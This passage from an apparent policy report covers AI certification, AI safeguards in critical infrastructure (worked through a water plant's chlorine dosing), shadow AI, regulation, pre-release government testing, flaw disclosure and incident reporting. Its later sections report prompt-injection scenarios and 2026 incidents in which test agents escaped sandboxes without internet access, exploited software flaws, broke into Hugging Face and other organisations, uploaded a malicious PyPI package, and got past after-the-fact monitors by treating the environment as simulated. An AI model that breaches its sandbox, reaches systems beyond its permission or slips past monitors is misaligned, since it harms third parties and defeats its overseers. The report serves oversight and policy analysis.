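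A certificate can also go out of date quickly. An assessor certified the American retailer Target under the payment card rules in September 2013, and by December thieves had taken about 40 million customers' card numbers. Comiter modelled his proposal for AI on the payment card rules.

Defenders of certification can reply that most organisations have more basic problems than box-ticking. Gekker and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. For the rest, even a box-ticking exercise would be an improvement. Many attacks also exploit failures that a checklist can catch, such as LiteLLM's unrevoked key and its token with excessive permissions.

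Some evidence suggests that basic certification helps. The British government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers five simple measures such as updating software, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, so not all of the difference is due to the scheme, but even a small part of that reduction would justify the modest cost. No equivalent evidence exists yet for AI. Insurers could help provide it by recording which certificates their AI customers hold.

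Mandatory security rules also affect who pays after an attack, because under the Product Liability Directive a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks one. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, an injured patient could use the seller's own assessment file as evidence against it, so falsely claiming compliance in that file would be riskier for the seller than it is now.

The worst outcome would be for buyers to trust certified AI systems too much. In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the chair of ETSI's AI security committee said that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems as a result of the work on EN 304 223. But the standard states that AI systems carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place, and the draft of EN 18282 offers no guarantee against all attacks. A hospital buying an AI system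 should ask for the assessment report as well as the certificate, and check which version the assessor tested, what access the system had and which tests it failed.

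## AI in critical infrastructure

An assessment report describes how an AI system behaved in tests. A water company also needs to know what its treatment plant will do when the system is wrong, because people will drink the water within hours.

Critical infrastructure means services such as electricity, water, transport, health care and banking, whose failure would seriously harm many people. Operators in all these sectors use systems that learn from data. The danger from these systems depends largely on whether a person sees their output before it takes effect.

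### Advice, office work and control

| Sector | Advice to a person | Automated office work | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecasts of demand and wind output | Replies to questions about outages | Charging and discharging batteries |
| Water | Likely leaks, suggested chemical doses | Billing letters | Pump schedules |
| Transport | Track that may soon fail | Claims for delayed trains | Traffic lights, driverless vehicles |
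| Health | Scans a doctor should see first | Discharge letters | Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose |
| Finance | Transactions worth investigating | Sorting loan documents | Blocking card payments |

AI systems in critical infrastructure may advise operators, automate office work or control equipment directly. Operators can reject an AI system's advice if they have time and another way to judge it. Office automation rarely injures anyone quickly, but it often handles confidential data. A system in direct control acts before anyone reviews its decision. An advisory system also controls the plant in practice if its operators accept everything it recommends.

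### Operational technology and its layers

Engineers usually describe operational technology (OT) with the Purdue model, which arranges a site's computers in levels from the machinery up to the office.

| Level | In a water plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensors, pumps, valves | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | A small computer that sets a pump's speed | Spotting odd readings |
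| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens for one process | Early warning of faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, planning | Language models and AI agents |

Security patches are harder to install in a water plant than in an office, where computers can restart overnight. The plant has to keep running, and a controller may be twenty years old, with a manufacturer that supports only one version of its software. Even an update that looks harmless can have unexpected effects. In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours.

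AI products are an awkward fit for critical infrastructure because a vendor may want to update its model every two weeks, while a plant may have only two maintenance periods a year in which to test anything.

### The December 2025 guidance at a water plant

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, wrote it together. Its four principles are to understand AI, assess whether to use it, govern it, and build in oversight and fail-safes. The guidance is not binding. A water company could follow it, for example, when buying a model that recommends how much chlorine to add to river water.

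The company first has to understand how the model could fail. A model trained during three dry years may do badly in a flood, because the river then carries much more mud and organic matter. Operators who rely on the model may also forget how to set doses themselves, so the agencies want staff to practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor. The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The company should therefore look for a narrow predictive model trained on plant readings.

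The company then has to assess whether it needs AI. Water plants already have controllers that raise the chlorine dose when flow increases and correct it when a sensor detects too little chlorine in the treated water. That correction comes late, because the water may take 40 minutes to reach the sensor. A model that uses upstream measurements could recommend a higher dose before muddy water arrives. On a river that rarely changes, this advantage is small, and the company should probably keep its existing controllers.

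The agencies recommend setting targets before buying an AI system. In their fictional example, a generator's owner wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The water company could ask for 10% less chlorine with no increase in low readings.

Governing the model means deciding who approves it, who maintains it and who is accountable for its mistakes. The agencies want testing to start away from the live plant and then move to realistic equipment. The company could then run the model silently for a year, including a flood season, and compare its recommendations with what operators did. It should also count false alarms. A model that checks the dose every minute and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time would produce about 526 false alarms a year, while the plant might have one real fault.

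#### What the model may read and write

The model needs readings of flow, temperature, acidity, cloudiness and chlorine, but not network diagrams or safety documents, which the agencies say remain valuable to attackers for a long time. Even flow readings can reveal how a plant operates if a model retains traces of them from training.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. Here, a one-way link could copy the readings to a separate computer, where the model displays a recommended dose. The model would send nothing to the plant, and an operator would type in the dose. An attacker who took over the model could still try to mislead the operator, but couldn't use the link to reach the pumps.

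#### Fixed limits

Chlorine needs time to kill germs, so engineers multiply concentration by contact time:

CT = *C* × *t*

*C* is the chlorine remaining in the water, in milligrams per litre, and *t* is the contact time in minutes. The World Health Organization recommends at least 0.5 mg/L after 30 minutes, a CT of 15. If water normally spends 40 minutes in the plant's contact tank, *C* must be at least 15/40, or about 0.38 mg/L. If the flow doubles, the water spends only 20 minutes there, and the minimum doubles to 0.75 mg/L. (Real rules also allow for temperature, acidity and how the water mixes.)

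An ordinary controller can calculate this minimum without the model and take over dosing if the measured chlorine falls too low or approaches the WHO's upper guideline of 5 mg/L. It can also reject any dose outside a preset range and any sudden jump. But if the model and the controller read the same sensor, somebody who falsifies its readings defeats both, so the controller needs its own sensor.

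A physical limit is harder to hack than one set in software. If a water plant's chlorine pump is too small to deliver more than 4 mg/L at normal flow, no software can make it do so. But at half the flow, the same pump could reach 8 mg/L, so the plant also needs a switch that slows the pump when flow drops.

In February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setting at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and reversed the change. Officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI never confirmed an intrusion, and a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. A fixed limit on the setting would have blocked the change whether a hacker or an employee made it.

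#### Overriding the model and running without it

The operator on duty should be able to reject a recommendation without asking anyone, and the vendor shouldn't be able to overrule her. But her approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If the model makes a recommendation every half hour and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one appears about every three weeks. With four operators sharing the work equally, each would see one about every twelve weeks, after approving almost a thousand good ones. The screen could help by showing the old controller's dose beside the model's and asking for a reason when the operator accepts a large difference.

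When the model fails, the plant should go back to the old controller, or to manual dosing if the controller fails too. The agencies want operators to set thresholds for switching in advance. For example, the company could stop using the model whenever its data is more than ten minutes old. It could also switch the model off for one shift a month, which would test the fallback and keep operators in practice.

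#### What the vendor must disclose

The agencies want buyers to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain which features use AI, provide a software bill of materials and say where the model runs. The water company should also ask whether the product works without the internet and whether the vendor trains models on plant data. The company should be able to turn AI features off.

The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, even if no software flaw is involved. This usefully extends ordinary security notices. The contract should set the disclosure deadline in hours, because many security contracts allow three days, and a plant could send out a lot of badly treated water in that time.

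### A review of the evidence on frontier AI

The water company would use a narrow model, but many operators are also adopting language models and agents. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how these affect the security of critical infrastructure. They screened 250 records from January 2015 to January 2026 and examined the 226 they kept using 50 questions. They sorted the risks into five groups: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways into a system, spread between systems, loss of human control, and organisations' ability to respond.

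In one illustrative scenario, a power-grid operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it. Neighbouring systems come under strain, other tools reuse the same bad information, and nobody is sure whether the vendor or the operator should fix it. The term "prompt injection" describes how the attack began but doesn't explain why it spread.

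Security research often assumes that defenders can inspect a model and repeat experiments offline, but infrastructure operators often have a vendor's closed model, old equipment and little time for testing. A defence that needs frequent retraining or full access to the model may therefore be useless in a power station, even if it works well in research experiments.

Thapa and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to contain a problem after it starts, as well as how accurately a detector spots it. Suppose a water plant's detector notices a bad dose in one minute, but an operator takes ten minutes to check it, fifteen to get a supervisor's agreement and five to change the dose. The total of 31 minutes is acceptable if water spends 40 minutes in the tank, but too slow if a high flow cuts that to 20. Letting the operator act without the supervisor's agreement would save 15 minutes, while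 a faster detector would save at most one.

The review explains how failures might happen better than it shows how often they do. Of the sources kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities and only 23 with spread between systems, but Thapa and colleagues warn that these counts don't measure how common or important the incidents are. They also chose the five groups in advance, so they may have overlooked risks that didn't fit. They kept 90% of the records they screened, so the results depend heavily on which 250 records they started with.

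### Staff who use AI without permission

A company can carefully vet its dosing model while its engineers paste plant drawings into a public chatbot. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this "shadow AI" in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). They interviewed 32 people from 27 Australian operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the operators were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications.

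All but one reported shadow AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people used it, and another said that anyone who denied having it was "probably dreaming". Staff mostly used it to save time when drafting documents, looking up regulations or writing code. Some uploaded engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and code containing personal information. One organisation's monitoring software recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month, although an alert doesn't prove that anything sensitive leaked.

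Shadow AI also arrived through approved software. Vendors switched on AI features with little notice, and one participant complained that vendors changed the underlying model whenever they wanted. In other cases, administrators installed tools themselves. An organisation that tracks only visits to public chatbots would miss both kinds of shadow AI.

Most operators preferred monitoring and training to banning AI tools, partly because a ban leads staff to use their own phones, which the company can't monitor. Many instead offered an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, which reduced unapproved use but didn't end it. DeepSeek was the only AI system that every organisation blocked, and they did so on government advice.

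The interviews turned up no major incident, no unapproved agents and no use in safety-critical work. This is only mildly reassuring, because the participants were mostly senior staff, who may not know what night-shift operators do on their phones, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed local practices and that other sectors, such as health and finance, may differ. The interviews also ended in April 2026, so the finding on agents may already be out of date.

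For the water plant, the worst case is probably an operator asking a public chatbot for a chlorine dose when the official model is down. The agencies rule out using language models for this kind of decision, and the company would have no record of the exchange. A printed dosing table beside the controls would be a cheap way to prevent this.

### How one failure reaches many operators

An outage at a shared supplier is the simplest way for operators to fail together. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted thousands of services for much of the day, including those of Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority.

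Four weeks later, Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage that took down ChatGPT and many other services for hours. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that identifies automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed. No error in the model itself caused the outage, and most of the people affected had probably never heard of the model.

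A shared model can also make the same mistake everywhere while appearing to work. Suppose 100 power companies each forecast demand with a typical error of 10 megawatts. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical error for the whole grid is 10 × √100, or 100 megawatts. If all 100 companies use the same model and its forecasts for an unusual heatwave are each 10 megawatts too low, the total error is 1,000 megawatts. A grid with 500 megawatts in reserve could cover the first error but not the second. An attacker could cause the same problem by poisoning the model.

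Thapa and colleagues add that protective AI systems may amplify a disturbance if several respond to it and react to one another's actions. They acknowledge that evidence for this kind of cascade is sparse.

Operators can reduce their shared exposure by running a model locally, or by staggering updates so that half of them wait a week. Their fallbacks also have to be separate, because if forty water companies lose the same model and all plan to call the vendor's engineers, most will have to wait. A regulator is better placed than any one company to notice this shared dependence, because a company usually can't see which models its neighbours use.

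### Binding rules

Few infrastructure laws mention AI, but most of them cover the computers on which it runs.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it means for AI | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large operators in 18 sectors | Manage risks from systems and direct suppliers | In force, though many countries were late with national laws |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Record technology contracts, plan exits, test systems | Applies since January 2025 |
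| AI Act (EU) | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Security, human oversight and logs | Infrastructure duties start in December 2027 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Existing operators, plus data centres and managed service providers | Wider supervision of suppliers | Still before Parliament |
| CIP standards (US) | Operators of the main power grid | Control changes and vet suppliers of important systems | In force |
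| Federal water law (US) | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assess risks every five years | In force, without detailed security standards |

#### The European Union

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of critical infrastructure must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and senior managers must approve the measures. A water company that uses a vendor's AI model for chlorine dosing must therefore consider the risks from that model. But the duty to examine suppliers' weaknesses focuses on direct suppliers. If the vendor rents the model from another developer, the water company can easily comply without learning much about that developer. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they hadn't fully done so.

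DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, goes further for finance. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, plan how to leave suppliers that support important functions, and consider whether a new contract would make it too dependent on one company. European authorities also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical. In November 2025 they named the first 19, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. DORA comes closer than the other rules to dealing with common-model failure. The water and energy sectors would benefit from a similar register.

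The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The chlorine model would probably qualify because its failure could make people ill, but a model that predicts when a pump will wear out probably wouldn't. Once the duties apply, the water company will have to keep the model's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Suppliers will register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. This hides useful details from attackers, but it also stops outsiders from seeing how many operators use the same system.

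#### The United Kingdom

Britain's current rules date from 2018 and cover a water company only if it supplies at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres and managed service providers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, so an AI vendor that many water companies depend on could come under direct supervision.

The UK cyber bill is close to becoming law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will return to the bill on 7 December. The duties will take longer to introduce. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to phase them in and consult on technical thresholds.

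Ministers turned to AI late in the bill's passage. On 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, leaving the details to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Other late amendments would let ministers restrict the use of risky technology suppliers in critical infrastructure (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*).

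Others think the bill does too little. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) describes a House of Lords committee report that urged ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough staff to enforce the rules. The criticism about enforcement seems particularly relevant to AI, because a water regulator that can't hire anyone who understands AI models will have to accept the company's own account of its safeguards.

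#### The United States and Australia

The United States regulates each sector separately. The main power grid has mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards require operators to control changes to important systems and manage risks from their suppliers, but they mostly do not cover local distribution networks.

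American water companies face much weaker rules than power companies, which can be fined for poorly documenting a software change. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. Larger water systems must still assess their own risks, but no federal rule sets limits for AI models used in chlorine dosing. A water company could therefore ignore all of the December 2025 guidance.

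Australia regulates critical infrastructure in 11 sectors under one law. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues explain that operators must register assets, report cyber incidents and run a risk management programme that covers suppliers. The law doesn't name particular technologies, so it already applies to AI. Yet shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without the organisation's approval, was widespread among the operators it covers, probably because a risk programme can deal only with tools that managers know about.

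### How strict the limits should be

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, which can mean giving up some efficiency gains. In 2016 Google said that a learning system had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40% by recommending settings. Two years later it let the system control the cooling directly and reported average savings of about 30%. The safeguards were similar to those at the imagined water plant: operators set the bounds, the local control system checked each instruction, and staff could return to ordinary control at any time. Google was describing its own product, and a cooling failure in a data centre is less serious than unsafe water, but the example shows that direct control can work within fixed limits.

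Human operators make dangerous mistakes too. In 1993 about 400,000 people in Milwaukee fell ill after a water treatment plant failed to remove a parasite from cloudy lake water. Operators had struggled to find the right dose of the chemical that makes dirt clump together. A model might have found the right dose sooner, but the plant had recently switched chemicals, so its past data would have been a poor guide.

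In 2000, contaminated water killed seven people in Walkerton, Ontario. A public inquiry found that continuous chlorine and cloudiness monitors, which were already ordinary equipment, would have prevented the outbreak. A utility that lacks such monitors should buy them before it considers AI.

The fixed limits largely determine how much autonomy a model can safely have. Suppose the chlorine model saves $40,000 a year, and its worst mistake would cost $20 million in illness and compensation. The savings would justify an added risk of at most 0.2% a year, and the company could hardly verify that the risk was that low. If fixed limits reduced the worst cost to $200,000, the company could tolerate an added risk of 20% a year. This calculation leaves out the cost of the limits, but a second sensor and a smaller pump are fairly cheap.

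Whether a human can approve an AI system's decisions depends partly on how much time is available. An operator at a water plant can reasonably approve a chlorine dose because the water spends 40 minutes in the tank. A grid operator can't approve each adjustment that keeps the power grid stable, since some have to happen within a second. A rule requiring human approval of these adjustments would in practice prohibit using AI for them, and operators would have to rely on older automatic controls. Those controls work well, so the loss may be small, but regulators could still let a narrow model adjust equipment within limits that it can't change.

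A strict ban is most justified for language models used in safety decisions and for any AI that can alter the emergency shutdown system. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the controllers meant to safely shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant. A model with access to such controllers would give attackers another route to them, and no saving in chlorine or electricity would justify that risk.

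## Government testing, vulnerability disclosure and incident reporting

A water company can guard only against failures it has heard of, and it will rarely be the first to find a flaw in a model that thousands of organisations use. Government testers may find the flaw before release, a researcher may find it later and tell the developer, or the developer may learn of it only after an attack. Whoever finds it then has to tell the people who can act, and in 2026 it sometimes took months for anyone to find out.

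### Testing before release

The US government first tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements did not include every leading developer or make the tests transparent to the public. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar tests in May 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had by then completed more than 40 assessments and had compared DeepSeek's models with American ones.

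On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives security agencies the leading role. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

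All of this is voluntary for developers. The order's deadlines bind only government agencies, and one clause rules out using the section to require licensing or approval of new models.

The tests measure how dangerous a model would be if an attacker used it, not how easily an attacker could turn it against its owner. A hospital, for example, couldn't tell from the results whether its chatbot follows instructions hidden in a letter. The order also doesn't mention checking models for backdoors.

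#### What has happened since the order

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline. The administration relaxed the restrictions weeks later, according to The Record. In the meantime, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

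Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to set the conditions for such restrictions, including disclosure and access to courts. That seems right, since a developer would struggle to challenge a decision based on an unpublished standard.

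The administration finished its detailed framework in August but showed it only to invited companies, which were not allowed to photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Semafor reports that companies that were not briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

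The framework excludes open models. Review before release arguably matters most for them, because a developer can't recall published weights. In the administration's defence, the best open models are some months behind the closed ones, so testers will usually have seen similar capabilities already.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The government has good reason to hide its test questions but much less reason to hide which developers face a review. An article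 in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, such as computing power, so that developers know whether they will be reviewed.

### How disclosure works for software

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the maker, who reproduces the problem and prepares a fix. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and the maker publishes the number with the fix. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a fix is ready. The catalogue gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, so buyers need software to match entries against their bills of materials.

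This works much less well for a language model.

| Step | Software package | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is affected | A numbered version | The developer may change the model, its filters or its hidden instructions under the same name |
| Reproduce the flaw | The same input usually gives the same result | The same prompt may work 3 times in 100 |
| Agree that it is a flaw | The program does something its author didn't intend | The developer may call it a known limitation |
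| Fix it | Rewrite the faulty lines | Add a filter or train further, though a reworded attack may still work |
| Warn others | Tell users of the package | Tell other developers too, because their models may have the same weakness |

Most of the arguments are about the third row. If every successful prompt injection earned a CVE number, the catalogue would fill with individual prompts, and blocking any one of them would not protect anyone for long. But developers can't close a report just by calling prompt injection an industry-wide problem, because some of the damage is preventable. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number in 2025 because it could close the route by which data left Copilot. For now, the best approach is probably to assign CVE numbers to excessive permissions and open data routes, which someone can fix, and to keep a separate record of prompts that work.

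#### Efforts to adapt it to models

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a central body that would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. The central body would save the most time, because a researcher who finds a prompt that exposes a flaw in five companies' models now has to find five contacts and follow five sets of rules.

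In September 2025 the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how to adapt disclosure programmes to cover ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. They advised developers to get their ordinary security in place first. That year Anthropic and OpenAI both offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks that defeated their safeguards on biological questions. Such bounties reward people for finding ways to misuse a model, so they do less for a hospital, whose main worry is that instructions in a letter from an outsider could hijack its chatbot.

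Researchers also take a legal risk. Many AI services prohibit attempts to bypass their safeguards, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting that she broke the terms of use. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI testing, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

The largest American effort addresses a different problem, the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI models can now find. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports, and a second system lets participants check flaws, rank them and coordinate fixes, according to The Record. This could prevent several companies from separately reporting the same bug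 to one unpaid maintainer.

GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find. Companies have some reason to hesitate, because a list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it, and the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, uses unpublished flaws to spy on foreign systems as well as to defend American ones.

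### Reporting deadlines after a compromise

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. Manufacturers file through a single platform that sends reports to a national cyber response team and ENISA, and they must also tell affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on sale and took effect well before the Act's main product duties begin.

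Suppose a large AI developer sells a medical app that runs on the developer's own general-purpose model. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, the developer discovers that an intruder has altered the model, which has been leaking patient records from an Irish hospital and an American one. The developer immediately tells both hospitals.

| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
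| Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m. | Developer | Response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Developer | Response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act, fuller notification |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Irish hospital | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Friday 15 January | Developer, if its shares trade in the US | Investors, in a public filing | Securities rules: four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
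| Saturday 16 January | Developer | EU AI Office | AI Act, under the code of practice: five days for a serious cyber breach |
| 14 February | Developer | Response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act, final report |
| 12 March | American hospital | Patients and the federal health department | Health privacy rules: 60 days at most |

The table assumes that the developer recognises the incident as material on the first day and files its fuller notification at the deadline. If the developer had found an exploited flaw rather than an intruder, its final report would be due 14 days after a fix became available.

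The AI Act entry applies only to makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and the five-day deadline comes from the voluntary code. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will normally allow 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It will have little effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

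The American entries concern investors and patient privacy, and neither would cover a model that gave dangerous advice without leaking anything. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's implementing rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing that rule. Suppliers to federal agencies may also have a reporting deadline in their contracts.

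Several of these reports contain the same facts, and the people writing them are often also trying to contain the incident. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place to file reports required under several EU laws. That would help, provided the authorities also pass warnings on to other buyers. Another hospital using the same model needs a warning within days, but most of the reports in the table go to officials who have no duty to warn it.

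### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The best recent evidence on detection and disclosure comes from developers' own tests. In 2026, several models broke into real organisations' systems while developers were measuring how well the models could hack. No outside attacker was involved, and the models were trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

OpenAI's test agents were supposed to have no direct internet access. Its technical report describes several missed warnings. By 26 May some agents had got online through a tool that supplies software packages, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July another alert led staff to evidence that agents had taken control of the tool. OpenAI reported a flaw to the tool's maker, JFrog, the next day and resumed testing on 7 July. By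 8 July agents were online again, and they soon found another unknown flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Disclosing the first flaw to JFrog was correct and followed the ordinary process, but it didn't contain the models, which could find new flaws faster than people could report and repair them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified the models as its own.

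That announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The first search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

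| | Hugging Face | First three Claude incidents | Fourth Claude incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | Earliest in April | January |
| Developer found it | 19 July | 24 July | August |
| Developer contacted victims | 20 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach | By early September |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July | September |
| From break-in to discovery | About a week | About three months for the earliest | At least six months |

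In one of the first three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to reach the company's database. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed a break-in.

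Anthropic acted fairly quickly once it knew what had happened. A legal requirement to tell victims within one day instead of three would have shortened a delay of up to three months by only two days. Reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can report them very late without missing a deadline. A duty to monitor dangerous tests as they run would have helped far more than a shorter deadline.

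When Anthropic later tested some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops a task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access. A simple network block would have prevented the Claude incidents.

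#### Which duties applied

No American law clearly required either developer to report. Congress has not defined an AI incident or said who should investigate one, and state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September. California's law, for example, mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The White House's framework has no process for public incident reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

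The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began after these break-ins, and would have been a poor fit for them anyway. The break-ins were not attacks on a product that OpenAI or Anthropic sold. JFrog's product did have an exploited flaw, but the duty to report such a flaw applies only if a "malicious actor" exploited it, and it is unclear whether a model trying to pass a test counts as one.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report such an incident. Its code of practice lists cyberattacks among the events that developers should report within five days, which would have given OpenAI until about 25 July. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, and stolen credentials may not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption fits OpenAI's internal prototype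 better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, because OpenAI had already begun to release Sol. The EU could close this gap by applying the reporting duty to any model that enters an outsider's system, whether or not the model is on the market.

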